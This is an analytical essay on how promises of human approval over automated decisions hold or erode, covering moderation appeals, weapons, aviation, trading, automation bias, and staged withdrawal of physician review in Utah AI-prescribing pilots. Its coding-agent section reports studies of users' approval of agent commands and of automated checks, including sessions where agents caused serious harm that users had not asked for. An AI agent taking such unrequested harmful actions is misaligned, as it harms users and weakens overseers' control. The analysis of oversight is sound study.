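The common format lets readers compare first decisions with complaints. The next table uses Trujillo and colleagues' totals for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, and complaint figures from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Both sets of figures cover the EU in the second half of 2025.

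| Platform | First decisions | Complaints | Share of complaints that succeeded | Reversals per 100 first decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 15.4 million | 46.2% | 2.8 |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 8.7 million | 39.9% | 6.2 |
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 6.6 million | 30.1% | 1.2 |
| YouTube, with advertisements | 78.2 million | 7.0 million | 9.6% | 0.9 |

The last column is approximate, because users may complain about a decision from an earlier period or about a platform's refusal to remove something. Users also choose which decisions to contest, so the success rate is not the error rate of all decisions.

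TikTok's users won 46 per cent of their complaints in an ordinary half-year. That is close to the 49 per cent that YouTube's creators won in the spring of 2020, when YouTube was deliberately removing too much, though the two companies may count complaints differently. On these figures, the people who review TikTok's appeals corrected more than seven million decisions in six months.

The figures also cast doubt on the precision that platforms have to publish for their software, meaning the share of items it acted on that broke the rules. Instagram reports 97 per cent, which implies about three mistakes in every 100 automated decisions. Yet it reversed about six in every 100 after complaints, and some users with good grounds presumably never complained. Reviewers may have made some of the mistakes, and the two figures may cover different decisions. If neither explains the gap, Instagram's software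 is less precise than the company reports. YouTube reported that its software catches only 0.15 per cent of the user content that breaks its rules, a figure so low that the company must have been measuring something else.

In 2020, when YouTube's reversal rate was 22 per cent, Matt Koval, who dealt with creators for the company, pointed out that a very high rate would suggest YouTube made many errors, while a much lower one would suggest it never corrected them. The 9.6 per cent rate in the EU might mean that first decisions have become more accurate, or that reviewers are too ready to confirm them. According to Maynard, YouTube also suspended users about 1.5 million times in the half-year for making "manifestly unfounded" complaints. A right to human review does little for users who can no longer complain, though some of them were surely abusing the system.

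YouTube says that every appeal "goes to human review". Nobody can verify this, or compliance with Article 20, from the published totals, but the totals don't rule out human review of every appeal. TikTok had more complaints than any other social platform in the table, and with about 3,700 EU moderators it would have had about 34 complaints per moderator each working day. A person could review that many properly, but the reports don't record how long the reviews took.

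Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. These bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and 85.5 per cent went against the platform. In the first half of the year they overturned 52 per cent of the decisions in closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. People who take a dispute this far probably have better cases than most, so neither figure measures how often platforms are wrong in general. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, based in Dublin, found that platforms had left up hateful posts as well as deleting legitimate ones, Courthouse News reports.

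Users submitted about one dispute to an outside body for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided themselves, so for nearly all users who complain, the platform's own reviewer is the last person who might look at their case.

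## What wears these promises down and what keeps them

The table lists the main promises from the preceding cases by date, with the cause that seems to have mattered most to each outcome.

| Who and when | Decision covered | Outcome by December 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, 1984 | Firing Patriot missiles only with approval | Reversed | Fast missiles ended approval; friendly-fire deaths brought it back |
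| FAA, until about 1986 | Two pilots on certain Citation jets | Reversed | Fatal accidents and broken conditions |
| Leaders of the Merc, 1987 | Trading a pit's products only in the pit while it was open | Abandoned | Competition from electronic exchanges |
| New York Stock Exchange, 2006 | Floor traders' judgment alongside automatic trading | Narrowed | Competition from faster markets |
| Israel Aerospace Industries, 2009 | Each Harop strike | Kept, as far as public evidence goes | Probably software that could not recognise the targets |
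| Pentagon, 2009 and 2011 | Use of force by uncrewed systems | Kept, as far as public evidence goes | Probably caution about unreliable weapons |
| British Ministry of Defence, 2011 | Having no fully autonomous weapons | Kept | A definition that no existing weapon met |
| Boeing, on the 737 MAX, 2017 | Final authority over the aircraft | Kept in wording only | Software that crews did not know about |
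| Google and Facebook, 2017–18 | How many people would work on reviewing content | Kept | A countable target with a close deadline |
| Google, 2018 | Building AI for weapons | Abandoned | Competition |
| YouTube, before March 2020 | Removing many of the videos that software flagged | Reversed | A shortage of reviewers, then too many mistakes |
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Launching nuclear weapons | Kept, as far as public evidence goes | A rare decision that can wait |
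| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons | Kept, as far as public evidence goes | Willingness to lose the business |
| Admiral Cooper, 2026 | The final decision on what to shoot | Unverifiable | Secret strike records |
| Ukraine's defence ministry, undated | Each drone strike | Narrowed, on the former minister's account | Jamming |
| Aviation regulators, long-standing | Two pilots at the controls of airliners | Kept | Certification |

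### How promises wear down

The need for speed gives organisations a reason to drop human approval but doesn't force them to. If an opportunity would pass before a person could respond, an organisation that can't accept losing it lets the machine act on its own. The Army began using the Patriot's automatic mode in 1991 for this reason. Ballistic missiles were no slower in 2003, but the Air Force restored approval that year because it had become more afraid of losing its own pilots.

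Losing communications can have the same effect, because remote approval needs a working link. Jamming in Ukraine pushed designers towards drones that finish an attack without an operator, although fibre-optic cables have let some operators stay connected.

If the number of decisions doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, either each review takes half as long or half the decisions go unreviewed. Hiring enough reviewers to keep up costs roughly in proportion to the volume, while running more software costs much less. Content moderation has mostly moved to software for this reason. Yet YouTube brought reviewers back in 2020, although uploads hadn't fallen, because its software had removed too many harmless videos.

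Competition matters most when a rival has made no such promise. The Merc gave up little by honouring its pledge until an all-electronic exchange in Frankfurt took a whole market from London within months. Google cited competition when it dropped its list of forbidden uses. Anthropic is a counterexample, since it has kept its restrictions while its rivals signed looser terms, though for less than a year.

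People can also keep the wording of a promise but change what it covers. The Merc treated five small contracts as a different product from one large one. A navy can count switching on a gun's automatic mode as approval of every shot that follows. Some people use broad definitions in good faith. The legal scholar Meg Leta Jones writes that "humans will always be in the loop" because people and machines depend on each other, and uses this to argue for more guidance on how to design automation. A new definition can also make a rule stricter, as when the Pentagon's 2023 definition of a target group stopped anyone from claiming to have "selected" every tank of a given model.

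### Why approval becomes routine

A person can also go on approving everything while paying less and less attention. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on earlier research about factories and cockpits to argue that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's skills then fade from lack of practice, as they did among Patriot officers. When something goes wrong, the operator has to take over in unusual conditions without a clear picture of what the process has been doing. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to build that picture.

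Watching is no easier, and experiments from 1950 had shown that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If a computer has the job because it can process more information faster than people can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so Bainbridge says the monitor has "an impossible task".

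Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on practice, simulators, and machines that fail obviously and make decisions at a pace people can follow. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to failures that unfold in seconds, and thought nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response was possible and failure would be unacceptable.

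Bainbridge also forecast that "there will always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems," because some tasks would not be worth the cost of automating and the public would not accept dangerous systems with no human component. This has held up well for airliners. But Bainbridge forecast only involvement, and people can be involved in a stock exchange without approving any trades.

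In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to a machine's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Each person did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the person then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source was well tested or still in training.

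People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and these rates combine good advice with bad, so they measure reliance on AI rather than excessive reliance. People also had good reason to take advice, because in the untimed practice rounds they identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

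The public may also be a poor guide to how soldiers behave. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found the military group better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias. This supports the case for training, but what the training teaches matters too. The Army had trained the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the system. According to the study, some risks also come from decisions high up in the organisation rather than from an operator's bias.

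People can overrule a machine's decision in the right setting. TikTok overturned 46 per cent of the European decisions that users appealed. An appeal reviewer knows that somebody objects, whereas an operator who sees one routine request after another has little reason to expect a problem.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve each action by default, which put a human in the loop for every command. Many users turned this off.

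Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used an AI agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

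That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were watching for danger. Users interrupted most often to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and another 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) found that users who kept approving permission requests by hand said yes to 97 per cent of them. Most requests are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session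 and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The decline is stronger evidence than the overall rate, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans so that users no longer have to approve each action. An automated check now reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. In October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The change didn't break a promise, but many users had already stopped approving each action on their own.

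### What oversight rules assume

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot oversee algorithms as the policies expect. Second, the policies make things worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and avoid blame for the harm by pointing to the human overseer. Green calls this "a false sense of security" and proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

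The criticism is strongest when nobody has tested the human's part. It is weaker for appeals, as the TikTok figures suggest, and for cockpits, where regulators have years of data on what two pilots can do.

A rule may also fail because it doesn't specify what the person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles. They apply to the cases in this history roughly as follows.

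| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias or unusual circumstances | A reviewer restores a harmless video |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency | A pilot disconnects a faulty stabiliser motor |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision more legitimate | A legal adviser explains why a strike is lawful |
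| Dignitary | Spare people from being judged only by a machine | A user's appeal goes to a person |
| Accountability | Take the responsibility or the blame | A commander answers for a weapon |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something, or represent human values | An operator presses a button to authorise a gun |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A Patriot crew must first set its launcher to ready |
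| Warm body | Keep a job for a person | A union defends the flight engineer's seat |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A broker handles an awkward order |

The same person can succeed in one role and fail in another. A commander who takes the blame for a bad strike provides accountability but hasn't corrected the mistake. Most assurances imply that the person will catch mistakes, but the actual arrangement may only establish whom to blame. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, and to state which role they want the person to fill.

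*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by classifying the ways such arrangements fail. Many of the failures are outside the human's control because they follow from earlier technical choices. The Citigroup trader's missing price data is an example of a failure that began before the human saw anything. The paper argues that British and EU law focuses on certain arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want, and it warns against making the human a scapegoat.

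### Withdrawal on a schedule

Some organisations announce from the start that human review will decrease. At first, reviewers must approve every decision. The organisation tracks how often they agree with the machine and reduces review once agreement is high enough. This breaks no promise, because the reduction was part of the announced plan.

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot of this kind in Utah, with the state's permission. Its app scans a patient's face, asks questions and prescribes from a short list of topical acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages.

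| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Not stated | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Not stated |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. Humans are in the loop only for the first 100 patients, because a physician who reads the case later cannot stop the prescription from going out, though a pharmacist presumably still could. The pilot lasts a year and the first two stages could take as little as 12 weeks, so for up to 40 weeks physicians might never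 look at about nine in ten prescriptions.

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. With so few patients, the safety condition would reveal only large problems. By a common rule of thumb, if none of 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6 per cent. The rate for acne creams is probably far lower, which makes them a sensible place to start, but the same test would be less adequate for riskier drugs.

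Utah is stricter with Legion, another company in its programme, whose AI renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must agree with physicians on more than 98 per cent of 250 requests that they review in advance, then on more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

A percentage like this depends on how people count. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of a third pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew. When they disagreed, a second physician reviewed the case, and counting approval by either physician raises the figure to 97 per cent. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95 per cent threshold on the first count and meet it on the second.

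Doctronic's pilot also shows that a planned end to human review may not happen quickly. In April the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, called for it to be suspended. In July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate the process soon.

Federal law could also get in the way. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal review.

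### What keeps promises

A binding rule helps partly because it applies to competitors too. No airline can undercut another by flying with one pilot, so none of them loses business by keeping two. But somebody has to check that people follow it. Many Citation owners broke the conditions of the FAA exemption that let them fly alone, before the agency withdrew it.

Certification puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the human, which stalled plans to have only one pilot at the controls during cruise. The original 737 MAX is the obvious case against relying on certification.

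A company that is liable for its machine's mistakes has a reason to keep a careful reviewer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from its AI's outputs. Companies elsewhere often have more protection. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, argues that contracts and existing legal doctrines distance the makers of AI products from the harm those products cause, and proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to the humans outside it. Until that happens, a company may benefit from keeping a powerless reviewer who can take the blame. Liability can also encourage automation, since Facebook's settlement with its moderators gave it a reason to employ fewer of them.

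Organised workers notice changes early and can make them politically difficult, as the pilots' unions did. But they don't always win, and sometimes they don't try to. The American pilots' union lost its fight over flight engineers in 1981, and the members of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, who had a veto over electronic trading, voted to give up their own protection.

Promises about rare decisions are easier to keep because nobody needs a large staff of reviewers or gets used to clicking "yes". Nuclear launch is the clearest example. But rarity helps only if the person also has time to think. American Patriot units rarely fired in the 2003 war, but automation still dominated because each engagement was so fast.

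Visible disasters have restored human control several times, because they turn a general worry into particular deaths that somebody has to explain. But they seem to discredit whichever safeguard failed, so they can also reduce human control when that safeguard was a person. After the Überlingen collision, aviation authorities ranked the computer's instructions above the controller's, and after Citigroup's error, the firm tightened its automatic limits.

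### When supervision beats approval

The case for moving people from approval to supervision is that a good automatic check can catch more than a bored human. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. The check stopped 800 commands that a person had approved. People stopped only six that it had allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total very little, to 943.

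Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own settings, and some may have used manual approval for their riskiest work.

Other fields provide some support. The fighter jets that pull themselves up have saved pilots who could not have approved anything. At Citigroup, a human approved the mistaken order three times, and automatic controls stopped about 57 per cent of its value before trading began. But supervisors at Knight Capital had 45 minutes to stop a runaway program and failed, and the first 737 MAX crews were supervising software they had never heard of.

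These cases suggest when the change is justified. The automatic check should first outperform the human reviewers in a test on the same mistakes. The supervisors must know what the machine can do and have the time and the means to stop it. The machine should have limits that work when nobody is paying attention, which Knight lacked. Finally, people should be able to undo most of its errors. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Missile strikes are always irreversible, so results from coding agents are a poor argument for taking people out of targeting.

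Even for software, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People also seem to review whole plans better than single commands. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command.
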